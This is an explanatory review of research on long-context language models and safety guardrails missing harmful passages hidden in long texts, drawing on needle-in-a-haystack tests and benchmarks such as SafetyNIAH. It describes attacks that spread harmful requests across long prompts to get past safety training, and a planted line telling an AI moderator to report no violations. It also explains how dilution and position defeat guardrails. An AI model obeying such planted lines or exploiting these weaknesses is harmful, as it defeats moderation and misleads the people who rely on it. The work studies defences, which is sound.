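# Whether long-context language models overlook harmful content hidden in lengthy texts

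## What it means for a model to overlook harmful content

Long-context language models can take in very long texts, such as a whole book or a year of correspondence, as a single input. People use them to summarise reports, answer questions about contracts and check online discussions for abuse. Suppose a forum moderator pastes a thread of 400 posts into such a model and asks whether anything in it breaks the forum's rules. One post, about halfway down, contains a two-sentence threat against another member. The model would flag that post if it were given alone. The question is whether the model still flags it among 399 harmless posts and, if not, why.

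The moderator could instead submit the posts one at a time. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, argue against this because it requires many separate requests, which cost money, and removes the context around each sentence. "I know where you park" may be a threat only in light of the posts before it. Small classifiers trained on labelled examples are cheaper, but they cannot process a whole document at once. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point to the same difficulty in systems that fetch documents to answer questions, and in cleaning the huge text collections that developers use to train new models.

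### Tokens, context windows and attention

Language models process text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. An older version of that guidance, *What are tokens and how to count them?*, puts a paragraph at about 100 tokens and one or two sentences at about 30. If each post is one paragraph, the moderator's thread is about 40,000 tokens, or 30,000 words, and the threat is less than a thousandth of it. That fraction is the prevalence of harm in the text. Each additional harmless post lowers the prevalence, which is called dilution.

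A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. The thread fits easily into current windows. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 (close to 700,000 words) can be input. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of 1,000,000 tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The size of a window doesn't measure how well a model uses the text it accepts.

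Attention is the mechanism by which a model combines information from different parts of its input. When the model processes a token, it assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, and the weights sum to one. The larger a token's weight, the more it contributes to the result. The model repeats this many times, in parallel and in successive layers, with different weights each time. Because the total is fixed and shared among all 400 posts, the threat's share can shrink as the thread grows. In the standard design, doubling the input's length also quadruples the computation that attention requires, according to a technology report excerpted by SoylentNews (2026).

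### What models do with short harmful texts

Developers usually protect a chat model in two ways. They train it to refuse harmful requests, and they run automated checks on its inputs or outputs. OpenAI describes doing both for GPT-6 Astra, with checks meant to block harmful responses. Many such checks are guardrails, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. On short inputs, the training generally works as intended. Haize Labs' *The Thorn in a HaizeStack Test for Long-Context Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that a model will refuse when it is given only a violent sentence and a question that invites it to repeat that sentence.

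Recall and precision together measure how well a model detects harmful content. Recall is the share of harmful sentences that the model flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. For example, if 10 of a text's 200 sentences are harmful and a model flags 8 sentences, 6 of them correctly, its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Accuracy is less informative when most sentences are harmless. The model also passes 188 harmless sentences correctly, so its accuracy is 194 out of 200, or 97%, but a model that never flagged anything would still score 95%. When a classifier gives one verdict on a whole input, the most relevant measure is unsafe recall, the share of truly unsafe inputs that it labels unsafe.

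Models that judge single sentences tend to have high recall and poor precision. Ghorbanpour and Fraser took hateful, offensive and toxic sentences from collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments and mixed them with harmless ones. They showed three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, one sentence at a time and asked for a yes or no. Llama-3 caught 89% of the hateful sentences, 89% of the offensive ones and 98% of the toxic ones, but only 48%, 43% and 28% of its flags were correct. It flagged 71% of the sentences in the hate speech collection, though only 38% were hateful. Qwen2.5 flagged sentences less readily, with recall from about 70% to 94% and precision from 47% to 59%.

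Precision also depends on how much of the material is harmful. Toxic comments made up about 11% of the Wikipedia collection. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser rebalanced it to half toxic and half harmless, Llama-3's precision rose from 28% to 76%, although the model behaved no differently. In both cases it caught 98% of the toxic comments, and the reported figures imply that it wrongly flagged about three in ten of the harmless ones. At that rate, checking the moderator's thread post by post would flag about 120 harmless posts along with the threat.

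Guardrails differ widely even on short text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) compared 15 guardrail configurations on 256-word inputs, each made of a safe or an unsafe sample with some neutral padding. Unsafe recall at this length ranged from 41% for ShieldGemma-9B to 92% for PolyGuard-7B, and it falls steeply in longer inputs. PolyGuard also labelled a third of the safe inputs unsafe, compared with 4% for ShieldGemma. Part of the spread comes from what each developer counts as unsafe. For example, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has a middle label, "controversial", and its unsafe recall is 88% in a strict setting and 57% in a loose one.

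This uneven baseline affects how to read any result on long text. A model that classifies a veiled insult as harmless when it appears alone has not overlooked the insult when it fails to flag it in a long thread. If a model has high recall because it flags most of what it receives, a longer text may make it flag less, which lowers its recall even if it can still tell harmful sentences from harmless ones as well as before. Any comparison therefore needs to include precision and the total number of flags as well as recall.

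### Three failures with the same output

Suppose the model reports that the thread has no violations. It may not have found the threat, in that nothing in its processing set that post apart from the others. It may have found the threat but left it out of its answer, perhaps because the moderator had also asked for a short summary of the dispute and the threat did not fit into one. Or the post may have included a line telling any AI moderator to report no violations, and the model found that line and followed it.

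Strictly speaking, a model overlooks harmful content only when it fails to find it. Researchers use the term "harm awareness" for a model's recognition that a text or request contains something harmful. They distinguish this from a safe response, which takes the harm into account and does not further it. A model can recognize the harm and still fail to respond safely.

The moderator sees the same words in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the model does not find the threat, it needs better detection. If it finds the threat but leaves it out, better detection does not help, and the developer has to change how the model responds. If it obeys a planted line, it has to learn to treat a document's contents as material rather than as instructions. Better detection might make this last problem worse, since the model would find the planted line more reliably. When a guardrail returns a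 single word, an outsider cannot tell from the output whether it missed the passage or registered it and gave it too little weight. Distinguishing the two requires further experiments or examining the model's internals.

### Where the harmful passage sits

What the model should do depends on where the harm is in the input. In the moderator's case, the harm is in text that the model is instructed to check for harm, so the right answer is to flag it. This text can also be another model's output. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of intermediate work, and Chen and colleagues note that these may contain harmful material that an output guardrail has to catch.

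Harmful content can also be part of the user's own request. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison might surround the request with pages of harmless text, and Chen and colleagues cite published attacks that distribute harmful instructions across long prompts to get past a model's safety training. The model should decline the harmful part. Here nobody has asked it to look for harm, so it has to notice the request while doing something else.

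Harmful content can also appear in a document that the request draws on. The user asks an innocent question about a long report, or a search system fetches several pages to answer a question, and one passage in the text is dangerous or abusive. The user may not know that the passage exists. The right response is harder to define here than in the other placements. A model answering a question about a report's budget chapter need not mention a slur in an appendix, but if the user asks about medicines and the attached leaflet lists a lethal dose as safe, the model should warn them. Testers therefore have to establish that a harmful passage mattered to the request before they count silence about it as a failure.

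A result from one placement needs further evidence before it can be applied to the others. A model that lists every abusive sentence when a moderator asks for them may still include a lethal dose in its answer to a patient who asked only when to take the tablets.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Most experiments on the question derive from a test that Greg Kamradt, a software developer, published in November 2023. According to the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, *Needle In A Haystack* works by placing a random fact, the needle, in a long text, the haystack, and asking the model to retrieve it. The tester repeats this with haystacks of many lengths and the needle at many depths, which produces a grid of scores. Kamradt tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 8 November and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on 21 November. In the Claude test, the haystack was a collection of essays about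 startups by the investor Paul Graham. The needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as San Francisco's best activity, and Kamradt asked the model for the most fun thing to do in the city.

Claude 2.1 often replied that the essays did not answer the question, and it scored 27%, according to Anthropic's December 2023 post *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. The post attributes the score to the model's reluctance to answer from a sentence that was out of place, rather than to a failure to find the needle. When Anthropic's staff began the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose to 98%.

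The jump alone does not show that the model had already noticed the needle, because the added words may have made it search more thoroughly. A trial with a long appropriations bill is better evidence. Anthropic's staff inserted a line declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day," and Claude mentioned the line but would not affirm that the holiday was real, so it had found the needle and held back from using it. Anthropic also found that Claude, with the original prompt, could answer a question about a sentence that belonged in the essays, wherever it appeared. But the added words improved performance on this question too, to between 90% and 95%, so the needle's being out of place was probably not the only cause of the original failures. The needle was harmless and the model is long out of date, but the case still matters for harmful content, since a threat in the middle of a discussion of parking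 permits is also out of place.

A model can also get a low score because of a grading error, even when it has found the needle. Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, a version in the British government's collection of AI tests, by default places the needle at 15 positions in texts of 15 lengths, from 10,000 to 120,000 tokens. A second model grades each answer from 1 to 10. In trials with two models from the French company Mistral, the grader gave low marks to some correct answers because their content was fictional, such as a needle about the first band to play on the Moon. At most needle positions, the grader called between 10% and 20% of the larger model's answers "unrelated", according to a rough count based on a search for that word in its explanations.

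To adapt the design to safety, Chen and colleagues used short samples labelled safe or unsafe in existing safety benchmarks as needles. They built the haystack from English Wikipedia, after discarding every passage that at least one of a set of guardrails had marked unsafe. The guardrail then has to give the long text the same label as the needle. This task differs from Kamradt's, in which the question named San Francisco and a model could look for the matching words. A guardrail has to recognise an instance of a broad category, and that instance may share no words with the guardrail's instructions.

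Lengthening the haystack also reduces the share of the text that the needle occupies and, if the filler is random, surrounds the needle with more material on other subjects. Any of these three changes could lower the score. To vary the subject separately, Chen and colleagues made two haystacks for each combination of needle, length and position, one from random Wikipedia passages and one from the passages closest in meaning to the needle.

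## Picking harmful sentences out of mixed text

Ghorbanpour and Fraser's experiment, released as a preprint in October 2025, closely resembles the moderator's problem. They gave a model a numbered list of harmful and harmless sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. In the prompt, they defined the kind of harm to look for, explained how it differs from related kinds and gave a worked example with four sentences. They told the model to reply with numbers only, in ascending order, and to output nothing if unsure.

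The sentences came from three collections, one each of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. For each list, the researchers chose the length, the share of harmful sentences, their position, and whether the harm was explicit or implicit. Llama-3-8B received prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B accept longer inputs, so they also received prompts of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. At about 30 tokens per sentence, the prompts held roughly 20 to 200 sentences for Llama-3 and up to 1,000 for the other two models. The researchers repeated each setting 128 times.

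As a baseline, the models also judged the same sentences one at a time. Llama-3 had high recall in this test, but fewer than half of its flags were correct. On a version of the hate speech collection that was half hateful and half harmless, Llama-3 caught 92% of the hateful sentences, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 60% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5 caught 79% and wrongly flagged about 31%.

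### The share of harmful sentences

At a fixed prompt length, recall and precision rose for all three models as the share of harmful sentences in the list increased from 5% to 50%. Recall fell as the prompt grew longer if the share stayed the same. The same patterns held at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens.

Precision would rise with the share of harmful sentences even if the models behaved no differently. Recall depends only on the harmful sentences, so its rise means that the models treated those sentences differently when more of the text was harmful.

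Ghorbanpour and Fraser summarise each result with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the harmful sentences and one for finding the harmless ones. An F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either of them is low. Both F1 scores count equally, even if 95 of 100 sentences are harmless.

When 5% to 10% of the sentences were harmful, Llama-3's macro-F1 on the hate speech and offensive collections was slightly higher for sentences given in one long list than for the same sentences given one at a time. It missed more harmful sentences in the list but raised fewer false alarms.

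The baseline is easy to beat when so few sentences are hateful. Suppose that 5 of 100 sentences are hateful and Llama-3 judges each one separately, with the same recall and false alarm rate as on the balanced collection. It would catch four or five of the hateful sentences and flag 57 harmless ones, for a macro-F1 of about 35%. A program that flagged five sentences at random would score about 50%. At low prevalence, a model can therefore improve its macro-F1 by flagging fewer sentences, without getting better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. This would help a moderator who has to read every flagged post but hurt one who must not miss a threat.

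The results for the shortest prompts are also based on few harmful sentences. A 600-token prompt with 5% harmful content contains about one harmful sentence, so 128 repeats contain about 128, and chance alone could move recall by several percentage points.

At higher shares of harmful sentences, the single-sentence baseline did better. Macro-F1 rose until about a quarter of the sentences were harmful, then levelled off or declined, most noticeably in longer prompts and for toxic comments. Recall and precision for harmful sentences kept rising throughout. The table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers for a model that reads lists of 100 sentences.

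| Harmful sentences | Sentences flagged | Correct flags | Recall, precision and F1 for harmful sentences | F1 for harmless sentences | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| 25 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 87% | 73% |
| 50 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When the number of harmful sentences rises from 25 to 50, this model gets better at finding harm, but it also wrongly flags 15 of 50 harmless sentences, up from 10 of 75. Its score for harmless sentences drops by 17 points while its score for harmful ones rises by only 10, so the average falls. Ghorbanpour and Fraser explain the real models' results the same way, saying that the models became more likely to flag any sentence when more of the text was harmful.

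They also suggest that the models have an implicit expectation of how common harm usually is, which makes them perform best near 25%. The recall figures don't need that explanation. Readers concerned about missed harm can take them simply to show that detection gets worse as harm becomes rarer. The experiment tested harmful shares only up to 50%, so the result does not cover texts that are mostly harmful.

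### Counting harm and locating it

The invented model in the table always flags as many sentences as there are harmful ones, but many of those it flags are harmless. The real models behaved somewhat like this. When Llama-3 judged sentences one at a time, it flagged 76% of the hate speech collection, half of which was hateful. When it judged sentences in lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share, and rose and fell with it. Qwen2.5 and Mistral did the same.

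Fixed error rates could not produce this pattern. Suppose that a model catches a fraction *r* of harmful sentences and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless ones. If a share *p* of the list is harmful, the share that the model flags is

*f* + (*r* − *f*) × *p*

This equals *p* at every value of *p* only if *r* is 1 and *f* is 0, as in a perfect classifier. These models were far from perfect, so their error rates must have changed with the make-up of the list. Whether a model flagged a sentence depended partly on the sentences around it. The models were not copying the share of harmful sentences in the worked example, since half of the example's sentences in the hate speech prompt were hateful.

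Ghorbanpour and Fraser propose that a list helps the model estimate more accurately how many sentences are harmful, but gives it too little evidence about which ones. However, they inferred the count from the length of each answer instead of asking the models for it, and a model that had to state a number might do better or worse.

A model's count of harmful sentences can be accurate even when it picks the wrong ones, because each false alarm offsets a missed sentence. A forum owner could still get a fair estimate of how much abuse the site contains from a list with many wrong entries. But a tester who checked only the total could pass a model that missed a threat and flagged a harmless joke instead.

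### Adding harmless sentences

Ghorbanpour and Fraser studied dilution by fixing the number of harmful sentences, at values from 10 to 100, and adding harmless ones until the list held as many as 200 sentences. Llama-3's recall and precision both fell. The other two models showed the same general pattern, though Qwen2.5 found more of the harmful sentences in short lists and Mistral was more stable as lists grew.

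For Qwen2.5 and Mistral, precision stayed similar across settings while recall fell, which suggests that the models flagged sentences less readily as the list grew. If the boundary between harmful and harmless had stayed fixed, every extra batch of harmless sentences would have brought more false alarms and lowered precision. Ghorbanpour and Fraser instead take the steady precision as a sign that the two models kept a consistent boundary.

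The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of dilution, because each added sentence lowers the share of harmful content but also lengthens the prompt and gives the model another item to judge. For guardrails, Chen and colleagues separated share from length by filling the same space with copies of the unsafe passage, and found that the falling share caused most of the decline in performance. No such control exists for the sentence lists.

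The number of items may itself affect performance. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on prompts containing between 2 and 2,000 harmless items. The models had to judge each item and combine the results, for example by counting the positive film reviews. The tests used only items that every model had judged correctly when given them one at a time. The success rate declined gradually at first, dropped noticeably above 200 items and fell below 20% at 2,000.

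Adding filler to every item, while keeping the number of items the same, raised the average item length from about 136 to 326 tokens but left success rates broadly unchanged. Across all the prompts, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length almost disappeared.

If harmful sentences work the same way, a list of 200 short posts is harder than one long document with the same number of tokens. This inference calls for caution because the filler was labeled irrelevant, which made it easier to ignore than an ordinary harmless post, and because a model succeeded only if it got every item right. A model that judges each item correctly 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 200 right only about 37% of the time. Some of the drop in success therefore comes from small errors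 adding up, and the models need not have judged each item much worse. Recall does not compound in this way, so the fall that Ghorbanpour and Fraser measured means that models missed a larger share of the harmful sentences.

### The form of the answer

The single-sentence test asked for a yes or no, while the long prompt asked for a list of numbers. This difference in format may have lowered the scores, whatever the effect of length. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) compared the two kinds of answer in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, using ordinary classification tasks such as sentiment and news topic. They tested seven models, including Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B.

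The models averaged 75.5% accuracy when labelling one text at a time and 72.3% when labelling every text in a batch of up to 100, so reading many texts together reduced accuracy only slightly. When the researchers instead asked the models to list the numbers of all the texts in a given class, accuracy was on average 32 points lower than in batch labelling. The gap appeared even with three or five texts.

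In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues replaced each news text with its correct label and asked the models to select the numbers again. The three strongest models were almost perfect, so the difficulty seems to come from classifying the texts and selecting their numbers in one step.

The 32-point loss can't be applied directly to harmful sentences, because Wang and colleagues asked about each class in a separate prompt and counted an error whenever a model put one text in two classes, while Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked about a single class. The answer format could still explain part of the gap between the single-sentence baseline and even the shortest lists. It cannot by itself explain why recall was lower in long lists than in short ones, since both used the same format. Repeating the experiment but asking for a verdict on every numbered sentence would show how much of the loss the format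 causes.

### Position in the list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested whether the position of harmful sentences affects detection, using prompts of 1,500 tokens, or about 50 sentences, a quarter of them harmful. They put the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the list, or spread them throughout. Recall and macro-F1 were generally highest when the harmful sentences came first and lowest when they came last.

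Mistral was a partial exception, doing slightly better on the offensive and toxic collections when the harmful sentences were in the middle than when they were at the beginning. The researchers suggest that this comes from sliding-window attention, a design in which each token can draw only on a limited stretch of the text before it. They did not test this idea, and a prompt of 1,500 tokens may be too short for the window to matter.

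When a quarter of the sentences in a list are harmful and all of them are in one third of the list, that third is 75% harmful, compared with about 25% for every part of a spread-out list. Yet the spread-out lists usually scored close to the average of the three packed ones. Bunching the harmful sentences together therefore seems to have made little difference at this length, and the models responded more to where the bunch was.

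The steady decline from beginning to end also differs from the pattern researchers often report with harmless facts, where models use the middle least. Wang and colleagues saw no clear effect of position when their models labelled every text in a batch. Position effects may depend on the task, and 50 sentences is a short span. A moderator could not safely conclude from this experiment that models are most likely to miss a threat at the end of a 400-post thread.

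### Explicit and implicit harm

Explicit harm includes slurs and open insults, while implicit harm depends on what the reader infers. The models missed implicit harm more often even when they saw one sentence at a time. The table gives the recall Ghorbanpour and Fraser report for single sentences, with explicit harm listed before implicit harm.

| Model | Hate speech | Offensive language | Toxic comments |
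|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 96% / 88% | 94% / 81% | 99% / 97% |
| Qwen2.5 | 89% / 69% | 87% / 59% | 98% / 88% |
| Mistral | 98% / 89% | 90% / 72% | 99% / 95% |

Qwen2.5 has the widest gaps and is also the most selective of the three models, which suggests that when a model flags fewer sentences, it misses veiled harm first. Llama-3 had high recall on implicit hate, but 40% of its flags in that test were wrong.

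In lists of 1,500 tokens with a quarter of the sentences harmful, models again had higher recall, precision and macro-F1 on explicit harm than on implicit harm. The same gap exists for single sentences, so this result does not show that long text reduces detection of implicit harm more than explicit harm. To show that, the gap would have to widen as the list grows, but the researchers tested the two types at only one length.

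If longer lists do make models more selective, though, they are more likely to miss implicit harm than explicit harm. The threat "I know where you park", for example, contains no word that would stand out among 399 posts about parking.

### How far the results reach

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2025), a revised and retitled version of the study, uses Llama-3.1 and covers 600 to 30,000 tokens. It reports the same patterns, but it is not an independent check. There are no known replications by other groups or runs of the same test on 2026 models.

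Results from newer models give some indirect evidence. In the March 2026 experiments by Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, GPT-5 succeeded in 82% of trials across all list sizes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60% and the older Llama 3.3 in 39%. No model succeeded in more than 40% of trials on lists of 1,000 or more items. Better models thus seem to handle longer lists before they fail, at least when the items are harmless and every item affects the answer. Finding a single rare item is a different task, and a model could do it well while still miscounting film reviews.

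Noisy labels could make the drop in recall in long lists look larger than it is. People disagree about what counts as offensive, so some sentences labelled harmful are probably mild. Because Llama-3 flags so much, it would flag many of these when they were presented alone, and each would count as correct. If it did not flag them in a list, its recall would fall even though its judgement had arguably improved. Noisy labels could not easily explain a missed slur or open threat.

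The sentences in each list also did not form a coherent text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser point out that this could make the task easier, since the model does not have to follow a conversation to understand a sentence.

Later work on real conversations has tended to avoid long inputs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), researchers split chat logs from the gaming platform into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each. They chose this length to provide enough context to judge each message, keep inputs manageable, and reduce the risk of models neglecting the middle of a long text. They did not test longer segments.

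Harmful content is also rarer in the moderator's thread than in anything the experiment tested. One threat in 400 posts is 0.25%, while the lowest share Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested was 1%, or about two sentences in a list of 200. The trend suggests that recall would be even lower at 0.25%, but it can't reliably show how much lower.

The prompt made the task easier by telling the models to look for harm and defining the kind they should find, so their misses did not come from being given another task. In everyday use, people more often ask for a summary or translation without mentioning harm, and length may matter differently there. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), longer harmful text barely changed how often most models produced a harmful response, although the rate rose considerably for Llama 2 and Llama 3 near their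 input limits.

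## Safety classifiers given long inputs

A large forum would probably send each thread to a safety classifier for a single verdict, rather than ask a chat model to list the abusive posts. If the classifier misses a threat and returns "safe", its output gives the moderator no list of posts to check and no sign of the mistake.

Developers build many of these classifiers for short text. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, a small guardrail that reads at most 512 tokens, or about five of the moderator's 400 posts. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra et al., 2025) gives the same limit for Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta trained to detect attempts to manipulate a chat model. Most commercial moderation services also cap text length, according to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), and OpenAI recommends pieces of 2,000 characters, about 500 tokens, for its own service. A classifier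 with such a limit reads only part of a long thread unless the operator splits the thread up. Larger guardrails can read the whole thread, but their verdicts may still get worse as the thread gets longer.

### The SafetyNIAH benchmark

The most detailed test is SafetyNIAH, which Chen and colleagues built by hiding safe and unsafe passages, called needles, in Wikipedia text. The needles come from 17 public safety benchmarks. Some are questions of about eight words, and others are model responses of several hundred. Each input has one needle, placed at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Inputs come in eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The longest are about 44,000 tokens, slightly more than the moderator's thread.

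The guardrail classifies a user's prompt in nearly two thirds of the inputs and a model's response, given with the user's query, in the rest. Each length has 2,200 unsafe inputs and 1,600 safe ones. The benchmarks' designers wrote some of the safe needles to resemble harmful requests so that they would catch classifiers that flag too much safe content.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 open guardrails, two of them in both strict and loose settings, giving 15 sets of results. The table shows four of these sets and the average of all 15.

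| Guardrail | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words | Safe recall, shortest / longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 84% / 57% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 26% | 14.5% | 92% / 98% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 85% / 95% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% | 81% / 80% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 44% | 23% | 87% / 88% |

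Average recall on unsafe inputs fell by 50 percentage points, with more than half of the drop occurring by 4,096 words. At the longest length, WildGuard detected two of the 2,200 unsafe inputs.

Chen and colleagues describe the fall as monotonic, meaning that recall never rises as inputs get longer. This is true of the average, but three guardrails recovered slightly. NemotronGuardV2 rose from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768, and NemotronGuardV3 rose from 14% to 17% between the two longest lengths in the published table. LlamaGuard4 caught only seven more of 2,200 inputs, which could be chance. All three stayed well below their recall on the shortest inputs.

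Safe recall, the share of safe inputs that a guardrail labels safe, changed little on average. Chen and colleagues report an average fall of 1.3 points, but their individual results average to a rise of 1.3. The average change is small because safe recall rose by 3 to 17 points in 11 of the 15 sets of results but fell in the other four, where the guardrails had begun to produce unreadable answers.

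As inputs grew longer, most of the guardrails flagged fewer of both the safe and the unsafe ones. LlamaGuard3 flagged 66% of the unsafe inputs and 8% of the safe ones at 256 words, but only 14.5% and 1.8% at 32,768 words, a fall of almost four fifths in both rates. One plausible reason is that filler dilutes harmless samples that look dangerous just as it dilutes dangerous ones, so false alarms disappear along with correct flags. LlamaGuard3 might still give unsafe texts higher scores than safe ones and only need a lower threshold for flagging them, but this can't be determined from yes-or-no verdicts alone.

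GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, by contrast, wrongly flagged about a fifth of the safe inputs at both the shortest and longest lengths, so its smaller drop in recall reflects a loss of accuracy and not a general tendency to flag less as inputs grow. It had the best recall on the longest inputs, but its operators would have to deal with many false alarms.

### Separating dilution from length

The table compares these inputs with the control set, in which copies of the unsafe needle fill the whole text. The averages cover the 13 guardrails, with the two Qwen3Guard models in their strict settings, so they differ slightly from those above.

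| What fills the text | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle and harmless filler | 76% | 25% | 51 points |
| Copies of the needle | 85% | 67.5% | 18 points |
| Gap between the two | 9 points | 42 points | |

Both length and dilution increase in the first row, while the text in the second is harmful throughout, so only length can explain the second row's fall. At any given length, the gap between the rows reflects the difference in how much of the text is harmful. If the two effects are additive, length accounts for 18 of the 51 points and dilution for the other 33, or about two thirds. Chen and colleagues link the dilution effect to a fall in the guardrails' attention to the needle.

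The control is imperfect. Filling the longest text takes about 1,100 copies of a 30-word request, which is unlike real user input. This repetition could make a guardrail more likely to flag the text, or less likely if the guardrail treats it as garbled. Copies also occupy the start and end of the text, where guardrails detect harm best, so some of the 33 points may come from the single needle's position.

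Chen and colleagues also sorted the diluted inputs by the needle's share of the words. Guardrails caught 74% of unsafe prompts and 84% of unsafe responses when the needle made up at least half of the text, but 32% and 34% when it made up less than 0.5%. This agrees with the control but adds little to it, because the inputs with the smallest shares are mostly the longest.

Long inputs can impair another kind of detector more. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studies kNNGuard, a guardrail that needs no training of its own. It runs a prompt through an ordinary language model and compares the model's internal state at the last token with stored states from 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. If the closest matches are mostly rejected prompts, the new prompt gets a high risk score. All the stored examples are at most 256 tokens long.

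Ronchetti measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it falls only if the detector gets worse at ranking prompts. The average across two small models fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000.

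These were naturally long prompts from a safety dataset, with harm throughout. When Ronchetti scored pieces from the beginning, middle and end with a separate text encoder, each piece separated harmful from harmless prompts about equally well. Dilution therefore can't be the main cause. The model's internal states shift as a prompt gets longer, so long prompts stop resembling the short stored examples. Replacing these with longer ones raised the score on long prompts to 0.722. Guardrails trained on short text may have a similar mismatch, which would fit the 18-point fall on repeated needles. Ronchetti did not test any such guardrails.

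### Position and surrounding text

Guardrails missed needles in the middle of a text more often than needles at the ends. For prompts, the difference in recall grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. For responses, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points, but at longer lengths recall was higher only at the start, and was about as low at the end as in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that guardrails check both ends of a prompt for a user's instructions, but mainly the start of a response for signs of harm.

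In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's much shorter lists, by contrast, harmful sentences were missed most often when they came at the end. If guardrails process the moderator's thread like a long prompt, the threat halfway through it is in one of the places where they are most likely to miss it.

The subject of the filler mattered much less. Guardrails caught slightly more unsafe needles when the surrounding passages were close to them in meaning, with an average gain of 2 to 4 points depending on the input length. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard was the only clear exception. Chen and colleagues propose that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to risk, but they did not test this explanation.

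They also replaced the English Wikipedia passages with real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia text, and tested six of the guardrails again.

| Filler | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 69% | 27% | 41 points |
| Code | 84% | 49% | 35 points |
| Chinese text | 72% | 39% | 33 points |

The same six guardrails lost about 50 points with English Wikipedia filler, so the main benchmark may somewhat overstate the fall in other kinds of text. The differences between the fillers are less certain than the fall itself, because the figures imply only about 50 unsafe needles for each filler at each length. Conversations most resemble a forum thread, and guardrails had the lowest recall on them at both lengths. Even at 256 words, recall was 15 points lower with conversations than with the same needles in code, perhaps because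 a harmful request stands out more among lines of code than among other people's messages.

### Unreadable answers and short context windows

Part of the measured fall comes from outputs with no verdict the scoring program could read, rather than from misjudged harm. At the longest length, these made up 40% of outputs for WildGuard, 36% for NemotronGuardV3, about 7% for both NemotronGuardV2 and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, and close to zero for the others. Chen and colleagues counted every such output as wrong, which lowers recall on both safe and unsafe inputs.

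An operator would have to decide how to handle texts that get no readable verdict. If the system blocked them all, WildGuard would stop about 40% of the longest unsafe texts and a similar share of the longest safe ones. That 40% is still less than half of its recall on short inputs, so unreadable outputs explain only part of its sharp drop in recall. They matter more for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, whose fall would shrink from 15 points to about 10 if they were excluded, assuming they occurred equally often on safe and unsafe inputs and rarely on short ones.

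Limited context windows partly explain other drops in recall. ShieldGemma labelled every input of 16,384 words or more as safe. Google built it on Gemma 2, which has a context window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,100 words, so these inputs were far longer than the model was designed to read. But ShieldGemma's recall had already dropped from 41% to 7% by 4,096 words, which fits in that window. Across all 15 sets of results, average recall fell by 29 percentage points between 256 and 4,096 words, and inputs that exceeded the context window probably caused little of that drop.

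### Whether one passage makes a text unsafe

SafetyNIAH gives a long text the same label as its needle. One could object that one rude sentence does not make 32,000 words of encyclopedia text unsafe in any useful sense, and that a guardrail which labels the text safe has reasonably judged it as a whole. The needles include both toxic chat messages and requests for dangerous instructions, and the objection is stronger for the toxic messages.

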